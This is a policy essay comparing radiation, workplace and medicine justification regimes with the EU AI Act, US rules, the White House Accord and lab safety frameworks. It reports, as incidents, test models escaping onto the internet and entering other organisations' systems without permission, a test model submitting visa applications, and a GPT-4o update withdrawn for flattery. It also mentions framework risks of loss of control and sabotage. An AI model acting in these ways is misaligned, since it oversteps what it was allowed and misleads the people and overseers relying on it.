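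In March 2026 the UK environment secretary approved a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* gives the reasons. The main benefits were low-carbon electricity that doesn't depend on the weather, and jobs, including up to 3,000 on site at the peak of construction. The drawbacks were radiation, waste, damage to wildlife and the chance of an accident. The most exposed members of the public would receive less than 0.3 mSv a year, compared with an average of 2.6 mSv from all sources, most of them natural. The reactor would produce more high-level waste per unit of energy than Britain's larger ones. A large nuclear accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but the government considered one very unlikely.

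The minister did not add these up on a common scale, and the guidance describes such comparisons as usually "subjective". The government also did not yet know the cost of the electricity, the amount of waste or the exact dose workers would receive, and Britain has no permanent disposal site for the most dangerous waste. In each case it relied on other regulators to keep the harm within limits later. That is reasonable for a type of reactor with thousands of reactor-years of experience and an established inspectorate. A minister who approved a new kind of AI system on the same terms would be relying on regulators with much less experience, and in many countries there would not yet be any regulators to rely on.

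The public had little part in the decision. The consultation drew 50 responses, but it asked whether the class of practice was new, whether its definition was suitable and whether the applicant had supplied enough information, not whether the reactor was justified. The government had expected to consult again on its proposed decision, but dropped that plan because it thought the evidence was clear. There was also little separation between promoter and judge. A public funding body had already awarded the design a grant of up to £210 million, and a state-owned company had chosen Rolls-Royce as its preferred bidder.

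British law forbids exposing people to an unjustified source of radiation but not developing one, so Rolls-Royce could design its reactor before the justification decision. Truman reports in *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* that the design completed the second step of a safety assessment in July 2024, the same month the industry applied for justification.

The rule also treats old and new practices differently. A class of practice that was lawfully under way before 6 February 2018 may continue without a decision. Under regulation 10, anyone may ask for a review if they have new and important evidence about how well a practice works or what it does to people. The minister must consider the request but may decline it. If a government copied this rule for AI, most of the systems now causing harm would count as existing practices, and their critics would have to supply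 the evidence.

### Is the exercise worth it?

Some people think Britain requires too much justification. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained that the country had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, according to the summary of its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). Truman quotes the taskforce's proposal to treat any reactor with planning permission, a site licence or a completed second-step safety assessment as automatically justified. The government agreed with the aim and planned a single application covering all reactors cooled by ordinary water.

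Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new nuclear power station, disagreed with the taskforce's approach while the taskforce was still at work. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argued that one purpose of justification is to test the industry's claims about benefits. This is a good argument against automatic approval, because a planning inspector examines one site and a safety inspector doesn't ask whether the country needs the electricity. A single decision for a family of similar reactors is easier to defend than automatic approval, since somebody still has to weigh the benefits against the harm once.

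Radiation experts also still have doubts about the principle. The ICRP introduced it in 1977 and has now set up a group to reconsider how to apply it. According to ICRP's *Task Group 124*, the open questions include how to compare benefits with harm, how to balance individual rights against the common good, and who should make the final decision.

### Workplaces: as low as reasonably practicable

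British law requires employers to reduce the risk to their workers, and to anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". For most dangerous activities, nobody has to decide that the activity does more good than harm.

The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The Board objected to the expense of shoring up its roadways. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may omit the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and the miner's widow won.

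The British duty is stricter than the negligence formula, under which the boiler chatbot's developer could skip a $40 million review by engineers because it would prevent only $25 million of injuries. The review would cost 1.6 times its benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion, so a company under the British duty would probably have to pay for it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider what an operator can afford when it judges whether a precaution is reasonably practicable. It requires reasonably practicable precautions against any reasonably foreseeable risk, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

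In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) added numbers for a person's chance of being killed by the activity in a year.

| Annual risk of death | How the HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Normally unacceptable, whatever the benefit |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Normally unacceptable, whatever the benefit |
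| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

In recent years, about one in 250,000 British workers has died in a workplace accident each year, a rate far below the upper limits. The duty to take reasonably practicable precautions therefore protects most people far more than the limits do.

The boiler case shows how limits on individual risk can overlook the total number of injuries. If we count brain damage as equal to death, each tenant's one-in-a-million risk is at the edge of what the HSE calls broadly acceptable, so inspectors would rarely look further, despite the 20 victims a year. Like ex ante contractualism, these limits let a company pass by spreading the same injuries over more people. The duty to take precautions corrects this, because a precaution does more good the more injuries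 it prevents.

Critics say that "gross disproportion" makes safety far too expensive. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* objects that reactor builders must replace ordinary cost-benefit analysis with ratios of 10:1 for some measures and 2:1 for others, and links this to the cost of Hinkley Point C, which may reach £46 billion. The HSE suggested such ratios at a public inquiry in the 1980s, and they are rules of thumb rather than law. Large reactors also go over budget for many reasons besides safety rules. But the critics are right that the word "gross" leaves a lot to the inspector's judgment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce wanted the government, rather than each regulator, to set the national standard for tolerable risk. AI developers would also need a standard set by government, since few could guess what an inspector would consider grossly disproportionate.

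### Medicines: approval that can be reversed

A company that wants to sell a new medicine normally tests it first on a few dozen people to see whether it is safe enough to study further, then on hundreds and finally thousands of patients. The later trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator approves the medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it. A benefit to society can't make up for harm to the patient, as it can under the ICRP's test.

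Clinical trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Companies therefore have to keep collecting reports of harm after approval, and regulators can restrict or withdraw the medicine.

The painkiller Vioxx shows why both kinds of evidence matter. American regulators approved it in 1999. A trial published the following year found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts. Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, in a placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 patients. In that trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo (Bresalier et al., 2005). The placebo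 could not have protected anyone, so Merck's explanation could not account for this difference, and the company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

Like the leukaemia patients in Hansson's example, a man who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx could not tell whether the drug was responsible. Routine reports from doctors did not settle the question, but comparison with a control group did, in a trial that Merck was running for another purpose. David Graham, an official at the American drug regulator, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

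Merck could keep developing other medicines without first accounting for the harm caused by its painkiller Vioxx. But when it applied to sell a similar painkiller, Arcoxia, the American regulator refused in 2007, after its advisers had voted 20 to 1 against approval. The harm from Vioxx counted against Arcoxia because Arcoxia was likely to share the fault, and it counted when Merck sought approval to sell the drug.

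### Treating a release as an experiment

AI developers often learn what a product does only after millions of people are using it. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that introducing a technology nobody has much experience of is an experiment on society. He lists sixteen conditions for doing it responsibly, based on the ethics of medical research. They include:

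- there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits;
- those running the experiment contain the risks, monitor the results and expand gradually;
- they can and will stop if things go wrong;
- the people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw;
- a democratically legitimate body has approved it;
- vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or stand to gain particularly from it;
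- hazards and benefits are fairly distributed, and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Applying these conditions would have caught some present harms early. If X had first offered Grok's image editing to a few thousand users and monitored their requests, it would probably have learned that they were using the tool to undress people, and learned it before the tool had produced millions of sexualised pictures. The list is less helpful when a technology meets all but one of the conditions, because van de Poel gives no formula for weighing them.

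In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) call on companies that test risky systems on the public to get better informed consent, keep existing safeguards in place and report harm more fully. They explicitly do not ask for randomised trials or burdensome tests of every product before release.

Millar and Heppner's best example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018. An experimental Uber car struck her as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car was a Volvo, and Uber had switched off its built-in emergency braking to test Uber's own software. Medical researchers normally may not withdraw a patient's standard treatment for an experiment, and Millar and Heppner think Uber should have followed a similar rule. Consent is the weaker part of their proposal, because passengers can consent to ride in an experimental car but pedestrians like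 Herzberg have no such chance. Van de Poel's demand for democratic approval is more realistic for people like her.

### Arguing ethics as engineers argue safety

In some industries, an engineer has to present a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The engineer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

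Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose doing the same for ethics. The argument's main claim is that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy" the system in its intended setting, a standard that closely resembles Scanlon's contractualism. To support this claim, a developer argues that the system benefits people, does no unjustified harm and respects their control over their own lives, and then shows that the benefits, risks and restrictions are fairly distributed. Transparency supports every step because people need the information behind an argument to check it.

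Porter and colleagues illustrate this with driverless taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station. The developer makes a table of everyone affected, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the operator and the city council. The table lists each group's benefits, its remaining risks and how the taxis limit its choices. Passengers might get cheaper journeys, while pedestrians get cleaner air and some risk of a collision. Anyone reading the table would see if one group had many risks and hardly any benefits.

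This method would have exposed the weakness in the boiler chatbot's case, because the tenants' row would have listed brain damage and no benefit. But it doesn't determine when a distribution is fair enough, and Porter and colleagues say it should support people's judgement rather than replace it.

Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had missed the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer that writes its own ethical case has a strong incentive to make the same mistake. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help write and check the argument, but this would work only if those people could see the evidence and object to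 it.

### A draft decision on companion chatbots for children

Suppose a government applied the radiation rule to chatbots that act as children's friends. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024, blaming its chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The government's decision might look like this.

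| Part of the decision | Draft |
|---|---|
| Class of practice | Supplying under-18s with a chatbot designed to act as a friend |
| Benefits claimed | Company for lonely children; practice in talking about feelings |
| Harms | Dependence; less time with friends; harmful replies to talk of suicide; loss of privacy |
| Unjustified without further analysis | Sexual or romantic role-play with a child |
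| Evidence from the applicant | Trials that compare children with and without access; all reports of serious harm |
| Conditions | Staff on hand when a child is in danger; limits on use at night; independent checks |
| Review | Anyone may submit new and important evidence |

Parts of this work well. The company has to name a benefit and produce evidence for it, whereas now it can just point to the number of users. Because the decision covers the whole class, a careful company doesn't lose its customers to a careless one. A government could adopt the ban on romantic role-play, which resembles the ban on radioactive toys, without waiting for a trial. The rule covers supplying the chatbot, so a developer could still train new models while the government considered the application.

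The largest gap is that conversation with an AI has no unit of dose. The ICRP assumes that each additional millisievert adds about the same risk, so regulators can add up doses from different sources and set a limit. Hours of conversation can't be added up this way, because ten minutes during a crisis may affect a child far more than a hundred hours of jokes. Researchers also can't agree in advance which results are harmful. In the Common Sense survey, almost a third of the users found talking to an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking to a friend, and a minister could count that as a benefit or as a sign of dependence.

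Medicine suggests a partial solution, since trials measure what happens to patients and don't need a unit that applies to every drug. But a trial of the chatbot would have to be large. If 2% of teenagers seriously harmed themselves each year and the chatbot raised this to 2.5%, researchers would need about 14,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could find that many, but giving a possibly harmful product to so many children would be hard to defend, especially under van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people. It would be better to start with adults, then move to small groups of teenagers under close supervision.

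Chatbots are also hard to group into classes because their purposes are open-ended. The British guidance expects the uses within a class to have broadly similar benefits and harms. A reactor produces heat and electricity, but a child may ask the same chatbot for help with fractions, gossip about a teacher and advice on how to die. If the class covers only products sold as companions, it misses the general-purpose chatbots that children can use as friends. Expanding it to every chatbot a child might befriend would make the minister weigh homework help against the risk of suicide in one decision. A chatbot can also change overnight, as Replika's users discovered, whereas a reactor's design stays much the same for decades.

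The benefits and harms also fall on different children. A shy boy may gain confidence from the chatbot while a depressed girl becomes more isolated. Under the ICRP's test, his gain could justify her loss as long as society benefited overall. If the harm came from radiation, the dose limit would still protect her. Chatbots have no unit of dose and therefore no such limit, so the test permits almost any harm to a few children if enough others benefit.

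Doctors justify radiation at three levels: its use in medicine generally, the particular procedure, and the procedure for the individual patient. ICRP's *C4 Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that its experts are exploring whether a similar approach would work outside medicine. Applying the third level to a companion chatbot would require someone to decide whether it was good for the individual child using it. Parents are the obvious people to decide, but they usually don't know what their child tells the chatbot. The company does know, but it has a conflict of interest because it earns money when the child keeps talking.

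## Do AI laws and company policies require a justification?

None of the main AI laws and company policies requires a developer to justify the harm its existing systems do before it trains a new model. Some require other justifications. In the European Union, a police force may have to show a judge why it needs to scan a crowd, and a developer may have to explain in writing why the risks of its next model are acceptable. The rules differ in which harms they cover, who reviews the reasons, and what happens if the reasons aren't good enough.

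### Permission to scan a crowd

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. The original bans have applied since February 2025. For example, companies may not build face databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and employers may not use software to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or catching someone suspected of a serious crime, and only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must first agree that the scan is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

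This is the closest any of these laws comes to the second and third premises of the justification argument, since the police have to give reasons and must stop if an independent person rejects those reasons. But it applies to police forces, not to the companies that make the software, and it doesn't cover national security.

It also doesn't cover searches of stored photographs, like those that led to the wrongful arrests in the United States. The Act treats such searches as high-risk and will usually require permission for them too. But police won't need permission to identify a suspect for the first time, which is when the software is most likely to pick out an innocent person.

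### A ban prompted by harm already done

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers tools built for this purpose, and also general image generators if users can predictably make such images with them and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

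Lawmakers adopted the ban in response to a present harm, about six months after people began using Grok to undress others in photographs. The preamble cites the "widespread use" of such systems. Companies must also correct misuse that they notice or that people report. So if users make sexual deepfakes with a company's image generator, the company may not sell its next generator in Europe if it has the same weakness.

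A company may still train an image-generating system despite the ban. The preamble says that the ban should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. More generally, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market.

The ban doesn't require companies to give a justification either. Like the ICRP's rule against radioactive toys, it prohibits a use regardless of its benefits in a particular case. The lawmakers justified the ban itself in the preamble, explaining why it was a proportionate limit on free expression and on the freedom to run a business.

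### High-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, assesses claims for benefits, decides who gets an ambulance first or is meant to influence how people vote. Before selling such a system, a developer has to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer usually certifies its own compliance. National authorities can later order a system off the market or demand changes to one that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

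Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. For example, a city that wanted to use software to flag doubtful benefit claims would have to describe how and how often it would use the software, whom the software might harm and how, who else it would affect, who would supervise it, and what the city would do if something went wrong. The city would then have to notify the regulator of the results but wouldn't need its approval.

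The assessment is a forecast of harm with a plan for dealing with it. It doesn't require an answer to the question the Dutch judges asked when they struck down SyRI, which was whether the benefit of catching fraud was worth the loss of privacy. A claimant can demand an explanation of the software's role in a decision against her, but, as Malgieri and Pasquale argued, an explanation doesn't show that the decision was right.

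Few of these duties applied at the end of 2026. They were due to take effect in August, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason was that the technical standards and many national regulators weren't ready. That is a fair reason, but employers and public bodies can keep using the systems in the meantime.

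Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, explains that a system already on the market will have to comply only if its developer substantially modifies it. For example, a company that starts selling software to rank job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new employers for years. A rival that launches in January 2028 has to comply from its first sale, and so does the first company if it redesigns its software to make it fairer. Discrimination law still applies to both, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave flawed systems unchanged, and it places the fewest requirements on systems that are already doing harm.

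The Act barely covers two of the harms behind the justification argument, job loss and misinformation. Software that helps an employer decide whom to dismiss is high-risk, but an employer who replaces all its staff with software has no duty under the Act to justify doing so. Developers must mark synthetic pictures, sound and text so that other software can recognise them, and they had until 2 December 2026 to do this for products already on sale. The Act doesn't treat an ordinary chatbot as high-risk just because it gives wrong answers, so the boiler chatbot's developer would mainly have to make sure that users knew they were talking to a machine.

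### The code of practice for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on the model. The developer must assess and reduce that risk.

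A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Unlike the rest of the Act's system, the code can require signatories to stop developing a model. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges that the model meets them. Around the time of release, the signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

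The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules for these models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick explains.

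Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with serious cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Job loss is not one of the systemic risks that the code specifies. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include false content, sexual images made without consent, and threats to privacy and "economic security". A developer could decide that mass unemployment threatens economic security, but the code doesn't say so, and a company that sells software to replace call-centre staff has little reason to reach that conclusion.

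Manipulation is closer to the harms in the persuasion experiments. A persuasive chatbot might count if a government used it on a whole electorate, but the developer decides how much manipulation is acceptable.

Harm from earlier models does count as evidence. Signatories must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models when they look for risks in a new one. They must also report serious injuries that their models have probably caused, normally within 15 days of finding out. If the boiler chatbot ran on one of these models and the model's developer had signed the code, that developer would have to report the tenants' injuries to the AI Office, and the injuries could affect the assessment of the next model.

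This resembles what happened to Merck when Vioxx hurt its application to sell Arcoxia. But the developer only has to show that the next model's systemic risks are acceptable. Twenty separate injuries a year might not count as a systemic risk, and the developer could meet the standard without telling the injured tenants why it was permissible to endanger them.

### American agencies

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on how federal agencies should use AI. If a system affected people's rights or safety, the agency had to adopt minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. The agency had to state the expected benefit, test the system in realistic conditions and assess its risks. It was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. If the system affected rights, the agency also had to consult the people affected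 and tell individuals when the AI contributed to a decision against them.

Agencies had to justify uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and were supposed to end any use they couldn't justify. They reported about 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, of which roughly 230 affected rights or safety. But the budget office gave about 200 of those 230 an extension of up to a year.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Agencies must still stop using a "high-impact" system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. They must test the system, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. An official must also formally accept the remaining risk. But the new memorandum dropped the test of whether benefits meaningfully outweigh risks, and each agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice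 that would seriously impede critical operations.

Whether a justification is finished before an AI system is used can depend on the agency, as it did with Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration officers use in the street. In the government's January 2026 inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed the app as high-impact and already in use, with its impact assessment still in progress. The deadline for the assessment was three months away, so the agency wasn't necessarily breaking the rule. But its officers were already scanning people before it had finished writing a justification for them to read.

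Neither memorandum restricts development. A developer whose system fails the minimum practices may lose a government customer, but it can keep training models and selling them to other customers.

### State laws on the largest developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report when they release a model, and normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

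The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The boiler chatbot would fall far short of the injury threshold, because it injures 20 tenants a year, each in a separate incident. Lost jobs and ordinary misinformation or surveillance don't count, however many people they affect. A developer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't have to stop training or selling anything.

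New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that rule in amendments agreed with the governor. Illinois passed a related law in July 2026. It will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

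The sponsors of the three laws evidently think the laws are not enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) calls on the leading laboratories to agree on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify. The sponsors think coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They note that AI agents have already hacked companies, but they treat this as a "warning shot" and do not ask the laboratories to answer to those companies.

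### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, though it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The June 2026 review of advanced models doesn't allow officials to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules of the review. The White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish them. A developer that passes a secret review may have satisfied officials, but the public can't judge whether the reasons were good.

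On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They committed to internal controls on their most advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the risks they agreed to monitor, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems on their own. The list does not include sexual deepfakes, although people have used xAI's Grok to make them.

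The accord does respond to one kind of present harm. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. In October, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first action by the government's new AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

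But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, the companies have promised to fix the problems, but not to stop training or withdraw a model.

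### What would make a company stop?

The leading developers also have safety frameworks. A company generally tests new models for dangerous capabilities and promises to strengthen its safeguards if a model passes some threshold. The company's own leaders decide whether it has kept the promise.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "high" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards are needed. Under the framework, training can be stopped only because of what a model might do, not because of harm that deployed models have already caused.

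OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it as easily with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

These conditions exclude most present harms. Fraudsters were impersonating relatives long before 2021. Job losses could cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would build up gradually and a government could respond. The conditions are sensible for deciding when to take emergency measures, but they don't help judge whether a company has treated people acceptably so far.

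Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version focuses on weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, models that might undermine human control, and harmful manipulation.

The companies disagree about persuasion. Under OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, a model could not be released if its persuasion risk was still rated "high" after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a "medium" risk in 2024. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would rely on rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. Google added manipulation to its framework the same year. A model meets Google's threshold if it can substantially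 change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and severe harm is likely to result. Anthropic said in 2024 that persuasion was a potential risk, but that nobody yet understood it well enough for the company to make commitments.

OpenAI's argument was reasonable because the shifts of opinion that researchers have measured so far are not a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. But the company's rules for users work only if it can tell who is campaigning. Testing before release could also catch a more persuasive model before anyone used it, which investigating misuse cannot do.

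None of the three frameworks requires a company to justify the harm its earlier models have done to people. OpenAI came closest to considering this outside these frameworks, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It then said its safety reviews would treat problems such as deception and hallucination (confidently making things up) as possible reasons to block a release.

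Under that policy, wrong answers could delay the next product. But OpenAI decides how many are too many, it doesn't owe an explanation to anyone who relied on them, and it can keep training while it fixes the problem. No company has a comparable policy on jobs. Anthropic's data on how people use Claude may help researchers detect job losses, but no amount of job loss would require the company to stop development.

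### Three present harms compared

The table shows how the rules treat misinformation, job loss and surveillance. None of them makes further development depend on justifying a present harm.

| Rule | Misinformation | Job loss | Surveillance | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: bans | Seriously harmful deception; sexual deepfakes | Not covered | Live face scans by police, with exceptions; scraping of faces | Sale or use must stop |
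| AI Act: high-risk duties, from December 2027 | AI meant to sway votes | Only AI that helps to hire, manage or dismiss people | Other face recognition; many police and border uses | Sale or use can be stopped |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale manipulation; false content as an example | Not named | Privacy as an example | Development or release stops, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
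| US memorandum M-25-21 | Only through agencies' own decisions | Only decisions about individual workers | Agencies' face recognition, outside national security systems | Agency must stop using the system |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Mainly fines |
| White House Accord | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No penalty |
| OpenAI | Outside the framework; hallucination can block a release | Not covered | Rules for users only | Release can stop; training only at the "critical" level |
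| Google DeepMind | Severe manipulation | Not covered | Rules for users only | Release can stop |
| Anthropic | Rules for users only | Not covered | Rules for users and contract terms | Company decides |

AI laws and company policies almost entirely omit job loss. Lawmakers may not have asked developers to justify it because they agree with Mill that competition wrongs nobody, or because they think unemployment is a matter for labour law and public spending. Neither reason explains why most of the rules for developers also omit surveillance. They probably omit it because they are about what a model can do, whereas the harm of surveillance depends mostly on who uses the model and whom they watch.

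## Would stopping development reduce the present harms?

Halting training would leave existing AI systems running. The fourth premise of the justification argument, that further development expands the activity doing the harm, is therefore truer of some present harms than of others, depending on whether the harm comes from using existing models, making models more capable, or building data centres.

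### Harms from models that already exist

Today's models are enough to cause most wrongful arrests, sexual deepfakes and cloned-voice frauds involving AI. The software that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit is now out of date. A ban on training better software would not have helped him, but checking where he was at the time of the crime probably would have.

A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In January 2026, after the scandal over Grok, X said it had stopped the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. This did not require pausing any training. But many image generators are free to download. Someone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and share copies, and neither the developer nor a court can get them all back.

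A halt could even increase the use of existing models, because training and running them take much the same chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training, and about $2 billion on running its models for users. If a government banned the training, the company would have a lot of spare computing capacity, and would probably use it to sell existing models more cheaply to more people. The government could also restrict wider deployment, but then most of the reduction in these harms would come from that restriction rather than from the ban on training.

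People can also make an existing model more harmful without training a larger one. In the persuasion experiments, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after researchers trained a second model to choose its replies. A halt that covered only large new models would leave campaigners and fraudsters free to do the same.

### Harms that grow with capability

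A halt would do more about job losses, though less than it seems. Suppose today's models could do 40% of a junior bookkeeper's work, but employers have handed over only 10%. After a halt, that share could still rise to 40% as more firms adopted the technology. Without a halt, it might reach 80%. A halt would not restore jobs already lost, but it would limit further losses and give governments time to prepare.

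Stopping development might also help some young people immediately. If firms have stopped hiring junior staff because they expect AI to do the work in a few years, a halt they believed would last would remove that reason.

A halt would stop developers from taking more books without permission, but it would not compensate the authors whose books they have already taken.

### Harms from construction

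The fourth premise fits data centres best. Each new one uses electricity and often a lot of water, and its cooling equipment and generators can make life unpleasant for the neighbours. Building more data centres adds to these harms, whatever the models inside are used for.

Even so, a halt in training would reduce data centre construction but not end it, because companies also need data centres to serve their existing customers. A family living next to a noisy data centre would notice no difference if its owner switched it from training models to running them. A halt in construction would address these harms more directly, and hundreds of American communities have tried one.

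### Do newer models cure old harms?

Developers can reply that the remedy for a faulty model is usually a better one. In face recognition, for example, the Metropolitan Police's recent alerts are far more accurate than South Wales Police's early ones, partly because of stricter settings. But police forces also use software more when it is accurate. The Met scanned about seven times as many faces in 2025 as the Welsh force may have scanned in 2017 and 2018 together. Better models have made a passer-by much less likely to be stopped by mistake but much more likely to be scanned, which is worse for anyone who objects to the scanning itself.

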